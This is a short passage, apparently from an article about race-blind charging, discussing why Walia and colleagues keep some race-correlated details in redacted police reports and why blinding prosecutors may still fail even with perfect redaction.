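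Removing everything that correlates with race would make the reports useless. The alleged offence correlates with race too, and a victim's exact words may be important evidence even if the dialect suggests the speaker's background. Walia and colleagues therefore keep such details and recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its list.

Blinding may also fail even with perfect redaction. In a county where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may picture a member of that group in every case and treat everyone more harshly. The redaction scores and the AUC don't measure whether race-blind charging changes prosecutors' decisions, but Walia and colleagues have completed a randomised trial to test this.
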